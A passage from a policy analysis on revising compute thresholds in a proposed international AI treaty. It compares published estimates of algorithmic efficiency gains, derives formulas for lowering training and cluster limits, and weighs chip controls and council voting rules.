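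Training techniques are harder to list. Nobody can measure a method that has not been invented, and publishing a list of banned methods would tell developers which ones work. Western governments faced a similar problem with the Novichok nerve agents and chose not to discuss them publicly, which left the agents outside inspection for more than 20 years. The list of approved techniques in Scher and colleagues' draft avoids revealing dangerous methods, because officials would publish only those they considered safe. They would still have to decide whether a developer's small variation on an approved method counts as the same method, without any equivalent of a processing score.

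## Measuring how fast training becomes more efficient

Researchers have to compare models to infer how much capability a given amount of training compute yields, whereas an exporter can calculate a chip's processing score from its data sheet. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates of the efficiency factor g that range from 3 to 60 a year. If g is 60, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take only 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP a year from now, barely above the monitoring threshold in MIRI's drafts.

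### Fitting scaling laws to published models

Scher and colleagues took their figure of 3 from a study of 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, recorded each model's size, its amount of training data, its publication date and its error in predicting standard test texts. They started from a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's error to its size and data. In simplified form it is

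L = A / N^α + B / D^β

where L is the error, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. To represent better methods, the researchers replaced N and D with "effective" amounts that grow exponentially with the publication date. A newer model then behaves like an older one with more parameters and more text. Training compute is roughly six times N times D, so adding the two growth rates gives the growth of effective compute.

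By this calculation, the compute needed for a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That makes g about 2.7, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. Of the around 90 versions of the equation tested, the ten best together gave a similar central figure but a wider interval, 1.5 to 17.6 months.

The main difficulty is that developers increased compute and improved their methods at the same time, so the data do not clearly show which reduced the error. The equation also assumes that all developers have equally good methods on any given date. In Epoch AI's review of the evidence, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the study's first author, Anson Ho, accepts that this assumption is false and reports a critic's argument that correcting it could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower. He also gives a wider interval for g, from 1.5 to 64,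 based on updated data. The study leaves out post-training and stops in 2023, so a treaty body could use it only as a record of past progress.

### Combining many benchmarks

A single benchmark is a poor measure of progress over several years, because early models score close to zero on it and later ones get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using 1,324 test scores. Their method gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. They then related capability to compute:

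capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the capability that extra compute adds when methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of

g = e^(Δb / k)

Estimating k required models that differed in compute but not in methods. Three families of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each, had enough data, and their average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so g was e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

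Because k is in the exponent, a small error in it changes g greatly. If k were 0.12, as the LLaMA 3.1 family suggests, the same rise in b would make g about 12. The full calculation gave 4 for LLaMA 2, 5 for the original LLaMA and 20 for LLaMA 3.1, and the confidence intervals together ran from 1 to 50.

The researchers also followed the models with the best methods (the highest b) instead of the most capable ones. This raised the central estimate to 9, with a range of 3 to 40. A developer working under a compute cap would try to get as much as possible from each operation, so 9 is probably the more relevant estimate for a treaty body.

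### Catch-up progress

Catch-up progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to match a capability that already exists. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) is a short analysis by Scher of models released from 2023 to 2025. He used an index that averages ten benchmarks and divided it into levels five points apart. For each level, he found the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line through them. The slope gives g.

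The median across levels was 16. An average weighted towards the levels Scher trusted most was 57, which he rounded to 60. After considering other studies, he estimated catch-up progress at 20 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

The results for individual levels ranged from 2 to about 30,000. The highest came from a level that xAI's Grok 3 reached first, using a very large amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level and, by outside estimates, used much less compute. As Scher says, methods did not improve that much in a week. When he removed Grok 3 and another compute-heavy model, the weighted average fell to 44 but the median stayed at 16, so the median is the safer figure.

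Scher also compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. About seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed it after about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP. At that rate, the training compute needed would fall by a factor of 47 a year. But the newer model "reasons" at length before answering and produced about seven times as much text on the same tests, so extra computation during use offset part of the reduction in training.

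Ho, Denain and colleagues tried a similar method in an appendix and got a median of 10, with results from 2 to 400. They considered it less reliable than their main approach because they had so little data. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher replies that their main approach depends on only 12 LLaMA models. One commenter on his post called the method unreliable but, when asked for a forecast on the same measure, predicted a fall of about 13-fold over the following year. Scher predicted 20-fold, so they disagreed much less about the likely number than about the method.

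### Removing innovations one at a time

The 2024 study implied that methods had become about 22,000 times more efficient in roughly a decade. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the innovations responsible. They trained small transformers, undid one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most improvements saved less than a factor of two. A modern transformer with all of them was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the main earlier design for language models, but multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7. A treaty body therefore could not estimate g by multiplying the savings claimed in published papers.

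Most of the missing progress appeared only when the researchers increased the compute. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The researchers extended these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the typical training compute for a notable model in 2023, and added estimates from other research. They calculated a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, two changes made up 88% of this gain: the move from LSTMs to transformers, and a better balance between model size and training data. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain over a decade may have been only about 20-fold.

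If gains depend on scale, g has no single value. The value of g also depends on which older method serves as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. If these models are trained with more compute every year, their efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but they are always about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the growth rate against that baseline is zero. A treaty body would learn more from a recent baseline, because a developer trying to evade a limit would not start from an LSTM.

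Slower progress at small scale would help inspectors, because tiny clusters would become dangerous later than a single value of g suggests. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues likewise found no compelling evidence that modern methods let extremely small models match much larger ones. But Gundlach and colleagues' largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, and they had to extrapolate over at least four orders of magnitude to reach 2023 levels of training compute. They did not run experiments on training data or post-training.

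### Estimates from 2026

Newer estimates differ. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It uses a regression to separate the effects of compute, release date and developer on scores in MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Progress shared across the industry reduced the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or a little over 3 per year.

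In the same data, the most efficient developers progressed much faster. Among the main companies, the least compute needed to reach a fairly low fixed score fell 50-fold in just over two years at most, or at least 6-fold a year. With small developers included, it fell close to 8,000-fold. Some companies used compute up to 61 times more efficiently than the small developers that served as the baseline, and two models from the same company could differ in efficiency by more than 40-fold. A prohibition threshold has to hold against the most efficient developer, and a 61-fold lead equals almost four years of progress at g = 3.

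In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) retrained models instead of comparing published ones. They combined seven public training recipes with seven public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, and used up to 10^19 FLOP per run. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model design and training reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Measured together, they reduced it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, less than the factor of 44 that multiplying the two separate figures would give.

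In his review, Ho estimates overall progress, including post-training, at about 10× per year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. He says his guess might change from one day to the next.

| Source | Evidence | Central estimate of g | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 231 models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 179 models on 38 benchmarks | 6 | 1 to 50 |
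| MIRI | Least compute at each test level, 2023–2025 | 16 (median) or 57 (weighted average) | 2 to 200, around an overall guess of 20 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments extended to 2023 budgets | 2.1 | None for the yearly rate |
| Mertens and colleagues | Shared progress across 809 models | Just over 3 | None for the yearly rate |
| Patel and Han | Old and new methods retrained at up to 10^19 FLOP | 1.57 | 1.49 to 1.65 |
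| Epoch AI | Ho's judgement of the literature | 10 | 2 to 50 |

Patel and Han's narrow range covers only the random variation in their experiments. Their result would have been different with other recipes or another test. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) points out that three sources agree on a rate of about 3 or 4: the 2024 study, a guess by Dario Amodei and a study of falling prices. But the 2024 study excludes post-training, and the price study measures the cost of using models rather than training them, so their agreement is of little use for estimating how fast a cap on training would weaken.

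### Why the numbers differ

Much of the gap comes from the difference between progress at the frontier and catch-up progress. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of the performance of leading models to the amount of compute used. Companies that follow need less compute because they know the result is possible, can copy published methods and can train on the leader's outputs. For a capability that already exists, a treaty body needs to measure catch-up progress, because it shows how little compute a developer now needs to reproduce that capability.

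Catch-up estimates track how much compute it takes to match a capability that already exists, so they can't cover the capabilities that worry the drafters most, which nobody has reached yet. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) suggests that efficiency may often improve faster before a capability first appears. A treaty body could know exactly how much compute developers need to match today's models and still not know when a permitted training run will produce a new and dangerous capability.

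The choice of test also affects how much progress is measured. When Mertens and colleagues replaced MMLU-Pro with difficult mathematics problems, their estimate of shared progress rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that an easy target makes better methods look unimportant, because early developers could reach it just by adding compute. With a hard target, early methods might need an enormous amount of compute, so the improvement looks huge. Developers also tune new models to popular tests, which exaggerates progress. A treaty body could reduce the effect of this tuning by keeping its questions secret.

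Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, makes catch-up faster. Ho's review gives the example of DistilBERT, which learned from BERT and kept 97% of its capability with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded models they knew to be distilled, to isolate the effect of training compute. Scher included them, which is the better choice for a treaty because models above MIRI's proposed limit are already free to download, and anyone trying to get around the limit could distill them. If no one could train a larger model, however, distillation would help developers catch up with existing models but would not give them a stronger model to learn from.

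Better data may explain more of the progress than better algorithms. Beren, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, calls "algorithmic progress" a misleading name for whatever remains after accounting for compute. The compute needed falls either way, so the cause makes no difference to a limit today, but it does matter for research controls. A ban that covered model design but let companies keep improving their training data could leave most of the progress untouched, if Patel and Han's result also holds for large models. They are unsure it does, because large models may depend less on carefully selected text.

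### Gains that a count of training FLOP misses

Scher and colleagues count post-training compute towards the limit, but post-training can improve a model far more than the small amount of compute it uses would indicate. Ho's review cites estimates that a single post-training method usually has the same effect as 5 to 30 times more training compute. Early reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, improved on science and mathematics tests by about as much as they would have with ten times more training compute. If post-training adds 1% to a run's compute, as Heim and Koessler found was usual, a model trained just under the limit could still perform like one trained with ten times as much compute.

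These figures measure one-off gains, so multiplying them does not give a yearly rate. The AI company Anthropic has informally estimated post-training progress at a factor of 3 per year, but has not published its reasoning. Companies disclose too little about their post-training compute for outsiders to calculate a trend.

A developer can also improve a finished model's answers by using more compute each time the model is run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a source of capability separate from larger training runs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times more training compute can cut the compute needed per use to about a tenth. If the reverse also holds, a developer held to a training limit could make up for a 10- to 100-fold shortfall in training compute by using about ten times as much compute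 on each answer.

Cost limits this route for a company with millions of users, but it may not stop a small group with one harmful goal. Scher cites a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 per success. Even a tenfold increase in that price would deter few attackers. The commenter who disputed his estimate of g expects cost to matter more for the difficult tasks that leading models are only beginning to manage. A treaty body could test each model at several levels of computation per answer to show what the model could do for a user willing to pay more.

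### What a treaty body could measure itself

To measure how fast training becomes more efficient, outside researchers need each model's training compute, capability and release date. They often have to guess the compute because companies keep it secret. Under Article XIII of the MIRI drafts, the technical body could test models from declared runs, and its inspectors would already know how much compute each run had used. With known compute and the same tests for every model, the body could avoid two of the largest sources of error in the published studies.

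However, declared runs would underestimate g, because the November draft confines them to approved techniques. If officials approved no new techniques for two years, the models they tested would show almost no progress, even if someone using banned methods could reach the same capability with a tenth of the compute. Inspectors should therefore treat the results as a minimum for g.

The body could get better evidence by training reference models itself. Hernandez and Brown did this on a small scale when they retrained 15 open image-recognition models. The compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7 times a year. Patel and Han's experiments are a more recent example. They trained each recipe at several amounts of compute, plotted the scores and found the smallest amount with which the new recipe matched the old one. The saving is

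saving = compute needed with the old recipe / compute needed with the new recipe

A treaty body could repeat the exercise every year with the same tests but at larger scales. A cluster of 16 H100s can perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week, so it could train all 49 of Patel and Han's combinations at that scale in about a year. A run of 10^24 FLOP would need 1,600 H100s for a week. The body could train many models at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP and a few near the prohibition threshold to check whether savings grow with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found.

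Reference runs have their own weaknesses. The result depends on how well the staff tune each recipe, and Patel and Han could not test every setting even for small models. In their experiment, the newer NeoX recipe did worse at the largest scale than the 2019 recipe it was meant to improve on, possibly because of noise in the test. Public recipes also leave out whatever companies keep secret. Since the treaty gives inspectors access to declared runs, it could require developers to supply their recipes for confidential testing.

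Testing banned methods is harder. To learn what a violator could achieve, the body would have to study techniques the treaty forbids everyone else to develop, and a leak could help violators. The body could limit the work to a secure site with staff from rival states and share only the measured saving with governments, but states without staff there would have to accept a number they could not check.

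### How a treaty would change the rate

Every published estimate covers a period in which companies could train larger models each year and publish much of what they learned. A treaty would change both conditions. Gundlach and colleagues argue that limits on compute may slow algorithmic progress, because some methods help only in large runs and researchers may overlook them in small ones. If most past gains came from using the transformer at ever larger scales, progress could slow sharply once runs stopped growing.

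One reason for doubt is that capabilities improved in the year before Ho's review without much growth in training compute. Ho thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does. Data work can continue under a compute cap, and a research ban would slow it only if the ban covered data as well as algorithms and governments could enforce it.

Even a ban that everyone obeyed would not bring g down to 1 immediately. The large differences between companies suggest that some have methods the rest of the industry lacks. If those methods spread as staff changed jobs, the compute a typical developer needs would keep falling even if nobody invented anything new. Secrecy would also deprive outside researchers of the papers and models they rely on, so the treaty body might end up with the only useful estimates.

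AI systems that do AI research could instead make efficiency improve faster. Economists describe the possible feedback with a number, r. Each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r. If r is above 1 and AI systems do the research, each improvement produces enough additional research to make the next one come faster. Ho reports that some estimates of r are above 1 and others are below it. Most of them assume that efficiency has improved threefold a year, so they would be higher if he is right that the rate is closer to tenfold. But they also leave out the possibility that progress depends on larger training runs, which would make runaway growth less likely.

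Ho thinks a runaway acceleration probably won't happen, but gives about a 15% chance that training will become 100,000 times more efficient within a year once AI research is automated. A capability that had taken 10^24 FLOP would then take 10^19, which one A100 can perform in about nine hours. No revision procedure could keep a compute limit useful after that. Scarce data might slow such an acceleration, but Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that it probably would not stop one. Patel and Han report a related point from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, that many past improvements in data are the kind that automated researchers could find by trial and error.

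A treaty body might notice a less extreme acceleration in time to act. Ho, Denain and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the pace of capability growth, and their method detected it within two to three months under moderate noise. But when they simulated steady progress, the method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation, which for a treaty body could mean an unscheduled round of reference runs. A cap would make a detected acceleration easier to interpret, because once developers had reached the cap, larger runs could no longer explain rising scores.

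## Calculating the new limit

To hold capability at its starting level, a revision body divides the prohibition threshold of 10^24 FLOP by g once for each year since the treaty began. The table uses four of the published estimates of g: 3, which Scher and colleagues adopted; 6, from the study of 38 benchmarks; and 16 and about 60, the median and weighted average from MIRI's analysis of catch-up progress.

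| g | Same capability after one year (FLOP) | After two years (FLOP) | Time until the figure reaches 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 4.2 years |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 2.6 years |
| 16 | 6.3 × 10^22 | 3.9 × 10^21 | 1.7 years |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10^22 | 2.8 × 10^20 | 1.1 years |

After two years, the highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of 400. The last column shows when a run below MIRI's monitoring threshold could reach the originally banned capability. At g = 16, this happens within two years. The monitoring threshold therefore has to fall at the same rate as the ban. After one year at g = 16, the threshold would be 6.3 × 10^20 FLOP, which a single A100 can perform in just over three weeks.

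### Whether the limit must fall as fast as efficiency rises

Heim and Koessler would object that such cuts may be too deep, because they treat efficiency gains as only the upper limit on how fast a threshold may need to fall. A given capability could become less risky if AI helped defenders of computer networks more than attackers, if there were fewer malicious users, or if society got better at coping with the harm.

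Suppose that after t years, better defences let society tolerate models equivalent to s times as much compute as before. The limit that keeps risk constant is then

limit = 10^24 × s / g^t

If s doubles every year and g is 3, the limit falls to 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP after two years instead of 1.1 × 10^23. If s grows faster than efficiency, the limit should rise.

This reasoning suits a law that manages the harm from models in use better than it suits a treaty meant to stop anyone from creating superintelligence. Scher and colleagues expect advanced AI to lead to at least one technology that is catastrophically dangerous and too difficult to defend against. They also think attackers could have the advantage for a while even where defenders would eventually win. If no defence works, s stays at 1, and the treaty has to cut its compute limit at the rate Heim and Koessler give as an upper bound.

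Efficiency gains may not be an upper limit for ordinary risks either. Malicious users may become more numerous, which would push s below 1. Heim and Koessler also suggest that efficiency gains can justify raising a threshold, because more start-ups and academics can train models above it and the rules become burdensome. Under a ban, the same trend lets more groups build the prohibited system, which is a reason to tighten the limit.

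A better argument for slower cuts is that the first limit may have been stricter than necessary. If the capability that the treaty must prevent would take 10^27 FLOP today, a fixed limit of 10^24 FLOP would stay below the required amount for 6.3 years at g = 3, or 2.5 years at g = 16. But nobody knows how much compute the dangerous capability would take, so the body cannot tell how much of that time is left.

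### Choosing a value of g

The body still has to pick one value from a very wide range. Epoch AI's review puts overall progress at 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Dividing a limit of 10^24 FLOP by 10 gives 10^23 FLOP after a year, with an even chance that the new limit is too loose. Dividing by 50 gives 2 × 10^22 FLOP and reduces that chance to about one in ten.

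The word "average" needs a definition. If the possible values follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the middle value is 10 but the arithmetic mean is about 22, because a few very high values pull it up. If a treaty required officials to use "the average estimate", they could choose between two values that differ by a factor of about two.

A body can choose more systematically by comparing the costs of the two kinds of error. Suppose that a limit ten times too loose does k times as much harm as one ten times too strict, and that the harm grows in proportion to the error on a logarithmic scale. The expected loss is then lowest if the body picks the value of g that has a probability of

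k / (1 + k)

of being at least as high as the true one. If both errors are equally bad, k is 1 and the body uses the central value, 10. If looseness is three times as bad, it uses the 75th percentile, about 23. At nine times it uses 50, and at 99 times nearly 190, which would take the limit down to about 5 × 10^21 FLOP after a single year.

States that fear human extinction will set k very high, and states that worry mainly about lost business will set it low. The parties could settle this disagreement before signature by writing a probability, such as 90%, into the treaty. Officials would then update the estimate of g without reopening the argument about how cautious to be.

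Setting the limit too low has drawbacks. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would forgo beneficial AI capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets. A very low limit also gives governments a reason to leave the treaty, and it may not reduce risk as much as its supporters hope. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that pauses while its supply of compute keeps growing. Its existing AI model continues to pose a risk during the pause, and the laboratory can catch up quickly afterwards.

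In one scenario, a 12-month pause at the start added 0.028 to the paper's measure of accumulated risk while it lasted and removed 0.201 afterwards. A pause that began after about month 13 raised the total risk. The benefit of an early pause depends on the assumption that the risk of each advance grows in proportion to the speed of progress. If it grows faster than that, the rush of progress after a pause could add risk. The paper also cites a warning from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that compute left unused under an international agreement could cause very fast progress once the agreement ended. A treaty that might lapse would therefore do better to restrict the number of chips as well as their use.

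### Allowing for gains before the next review

A new limit also has to hold until its replacement takes effect. The body can allow for this with

limit = C / (g^T × m)

where C is the compute that the capability took when researchers gathered the evidence, T is the number of years from then until the next limit takes effect, and m is a margin for gains that g does not include. If the evidence is six months old when the limit takes effect and the limit lasts a year, T is 1.5. With C at 10^24 FLOP and no extra margin, the limit is 1.9 × 10^23 at g = 3 and 1.6 × 10^22 at g = 16.

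Heim and Koessler suggest a buffer of about a factor of ten for m, to cover future improvements in post-training. They doubt that a larger buffer is necessary, because they do not expect post-training to let a model match others trained with orders of magnitude more compute. With m = 10 and g = 3, the limit falls to 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP. The body should apply this margin only once, since repeating it at every yearly review would turn each threefold cut into a thirtyfold one. It should also check whether its estimate of g already includes post-training, as Epoch AI's does. No margin on training compute fully covers computation during use, which *Beyond Training* (2026) calls the dominant way of producing new capability at the frontier.

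The margin can also be thought of as time. *AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes setting the limit by how long a violator would need to reach dangerous capabilities, much as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was designed around the time needed to make material for a bomb. Existing models help researchers build their successors, so a higher limit leaves less time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) similarly concludes that a pause between two leading powers lasts only while each still has time to respond to a secret advance by the other.

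Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP to train and a government secretly diverts 10,000 H100s to training it. At full rated speed, the chips would need about 117 days. A year later, they would need 39 days if g is 3, or about a week if g is 16. Lowering the legal limit does little to lengthen this time, because the violator ignores the limit. The lower limit helps by keeping permitted models, and the research they speed up, further from the dangerous level. To regain the rest of the lost time, the parties have to reduce the number of chips a violator could use.

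### The lower bound set by hardware

Inspectors can rely on chip controls to enforce a limit only if the chips outside monitored facilities would take a long time to break it. The November draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* gives their capacity as 15,840 trillion operations per second. At that rate, a group would need two years to break the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP but only 73 days to break a limit of 10^23. At half the rated speed, breaking the lower limit would take 146 days.

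The same 16 chips can perform 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. At g = 3, the first yearly cut lowers the threshold to 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which the chips could reach in less than a year. To keep the original two-year delay, the council has to lower the cluster limit in the same proportion as the threshold.

| g | Time for 16 H100s to reach the new limit after one year of cuts | After two years of cuts | Cluster limit that keeps a two-year delay, after one year (H100-equivalents) | After two years |
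|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 244 days | 81 days | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 122 days | 20 days | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| 16 | 46 days | 2.9 days | 1.0 | 0.06 |
| 60 | 12 days | 5 hours | 0.3 | 0.004 |

The best gaming graphics cards of 2025 have roughly a fifth of an H100's processing speed. The cluster limit would fall to the level of a computer with one such card after about four years at g = 3, two and a half years at g = 6, and 19 months at g = 16. This may take longer if efficiency improves more slowly at small scale. Scher and colleagues think monitoring consumer computers would be morally undesirable even if it were possible.

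Hidden developers could also link several clusters, which MIRI identifies as a loophole in the draft's definition of a covered cluster. Ten clusters of 16 H100s could perform 10^23 FLOP in about a week, plus any time lost to slow connections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres for this reason.

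Lower limits also make inspectors' work harder inside declared facilities. Scher and Thiergart describe a form of accounting in which a data centre records what its chips do and shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. A data centre with 100,000 H100s can perform 10^24 FLOP in 2.8 hours. If the limit fell to 6.3 × 10^22, inspectors would have to account for all but about ten minutes of its capacity, and do so across many such sites.

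### Controlling chip production instead

Once the cluster limit is low enough to cover ordinary computers, lowering the training limit further mainly restricts developers who would obey anyway. Some proposals therefore control the supply of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a series of controls that starts with tracking new chips, then stops production at any factory that inspectors cannot track, and in the worst case stops all production of new chips. They think chip tracking gets harder as a violation takes fewer chips, but does not fundamentally fail at any particular cluster size. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, argues that stopping production would be simple because governments would need to watch only a few key suppliers.

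In early October 2026, a working paper by more than two dozen researchers proposed a less drastic measure, a "hardwired pause". Three of them, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, explain in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* that factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models but could make chips for inference (running finished models). Some of these chips would have an approved model built into their circuits. Governments would phase out the older chips as new ones became available. In *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, published in Nautilus, Holliday says that inference-only chips would restrict the operations needed for training, so even a large number of them could not train a new model efficiently.

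The researchers think a pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient. Fithian estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, which would be very hard to disguise. If those chips were only as fast as H100s and ran at half speed for four months, they performed about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. After ten years at g = 3, matching Astra would take about 9 × 10^21 FLOP, which 16 H100s can perform in less than a week. A decade-long pause would therefore require much slower efficiency gains or the removal of nearly all the old chips.

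The proposal relies on removing existing chips, which is also its main difficulty. Writing in Mint, the three researchers acknowledge that countries might not sustain a pause without a sufficiently complete census of those chips. They add that the owners of approved models could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulated them. Until the old chips were removed, inspectors would still have to check that they were not being used for training. Scher and Thiergart list inference-only chips among the tools that engineers need to start developing early, so these chips might not be available when a treaty took effect.

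Chip controls do not stop algorithms from improving, so *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests that governments may also have to restrict algorithmic progress, depending on how capable AI has become. *The Closing Window* concludes that if a catastrophically dangerous model already exists, inspectors would need to monitor even small clusters capable of running it, because nobody would have to train a new one.

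### Discretion, formulas and automatic cuts

A treaty could let experts set the limit at their discretion, require them to follow a published formula, or lower the limit automatically each year unless the revision body decides otherwise. Experts with full discretion can consider evidence that no formula covers, such as a sudden invention or a worrying test result. But they can also delay a decision, as the European Commission has done, and governments can press them to justify the governments' preferred number.

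A formula like the one above lets outsiders check the result and developers predict it. Governments would still argue about g, but they would have to do so by disputing particular tests and training runs. The treaty should fix the probability level and the margin, and experts should supply the measurements.

The formula should not depend on the size of recent training runs, unlike the one Erben and colleagues considered for the EU. Under a ban, no new lawful run can exceed the current limit. If officials set the new limit at a tenth of the largest recent lawful run, they would cut it at least tenfold at every review, regardless of changes in efficiency.

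An automatic cut removes the advantage of delay, because the limit falls even if nobody acts. The parties to the Montreal Protocol did something similar when they set more than 20 years of HCFC limits in one decision. But a schedule fixed in advance can be wrong. The next table shows how capable the largest permitted training run could be after two years, measured by the compute that the same capability would have required when the treaty began. The aim is to keep this figure at 10^24 FLOP.

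| True g | Fixed limit | Cut threefold each year | Cut sixteenfold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 × 10^24 | 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^22 |
| 6 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^23 |
| 16 | 2.6 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^25 | 10^24 |
| 60 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 4 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^25 |

If g is 16, a threefold yearly cut is too small, but after two years it still leaves permitted runs one-ninth as capable, on this measure, as they would be under a fixed limit. A sixteenfold cut protects against faster progress, but if g is really 3, it reduces permitted capability almost thirtyfold in two years. The best arrangement is probably a modest automatic cut that a yearly calculation from the formula can replace. Heim and Koessler likewise want regulators to be able to correct a threshold that moves automatically. The schedule also needs a point at which the parties must review the hardware rules, such as when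 a run on unmonitored chips could exceed the next limit within a year. Otherwise the limit would keep falling after inspectors could no longer enforce it.

Capability tests could trigger a further cut without an estimate of g. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that a developer stop certain work whenever its model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, and that other developers, once notified, pause related work too. A treaty could use the same event to trigger a new limit. If a model trained with 4 × 10^23 FLOP failed, the body would replace C with that figure. With g = 3, T = 1.5 and no extra margin, the limit would become 7.7 × 10^22 FLOP.

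A failed test is a good reason to lower the limit immediately, even though the cut would come too late to prevent the model that failed from being trained. Because tests can miss a capability, a pass is only a weak reason to cancel a scheduled cut.

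## Choosing a voting rule

A formula gives the revision body a proposed limit, but governments still have to adopt it, and some will want to refuse. The voting rule determines what effect a refusal has. Suppose a treaty body's technical staff propose cutting the prohibition threshold from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP, and the United States is the only council member to oppose the cut. Some rules would bind the United States to the new limit anyway, some would let it block the change for everyone, and some would let it keep the old limit for itself alone.

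### A tenfold cut under eight rules

The table applies eight voting rules to the council of five permanent and ten elected members in the treaty draft from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, assuming that all 15 vote. The double majority here requires votes from more than half of the permanent members and more than half of the elected ones.

| Rule | Fewest members who can block | Members the rule can bind against their will | Result if only the United States opposes |
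|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 1 | None | Fails |
| Simple majority (8 votes) | 8 | Up to 7 | Passes |
| Two-thirds (10 votes) | 6 | Up to 5 | Passes |
| Three-quarters (12 votes) | 4 | Up to 3 | Passes |
| Double majority | 3 permanent or 5 elected | Up to 2 permanent and 4 elected | Passes |
| Simple majority with over half of world AI compute | 1 (the United States) | Up to 7, but never the United States | Fails |
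| Simple majority with a veto for permanent members | 1 permanent | Up to 7 elected | Fails |
| Adoption unless a third of members object | 5 | Up to 4 | Takes effect |

If the council reaches no decision, the old limit stays in force under every rule except the one in the last row, where the new limit takes effect automatically. States outside the council have no vote under any of these rules. If China were the lone opponent, the results would be the same except under the compute rule, where the cut would pass because China has too little compute to block it.

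A simple majority is the easiest to reach, but it would let eight states with hardly any AI industry set a limit for the United States and China, which have only two of the 15 votes. Raising the required majority helps an outvoted power only if it can find allies. The United States would need five allies to block a limit under a two-thirds rule and three under a three-quarters rule. Abstentions can make blocking easier where a treaty counts only members present and voting. If five members abstained, four votes would be enough to block a limit under the two-thirds rule, instead of six.

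A double majority, like the one in the Montreal Protocol, protects groups of states. Its effect on a compute treaty would depend on how negotiators drew the groups. If one group contained only the United States and China, each would have a veto, because a majority of two is both. If the group instead contained the ten states with the most AI compute, six would be a majority, so neither power could block a cut in the limits alone.

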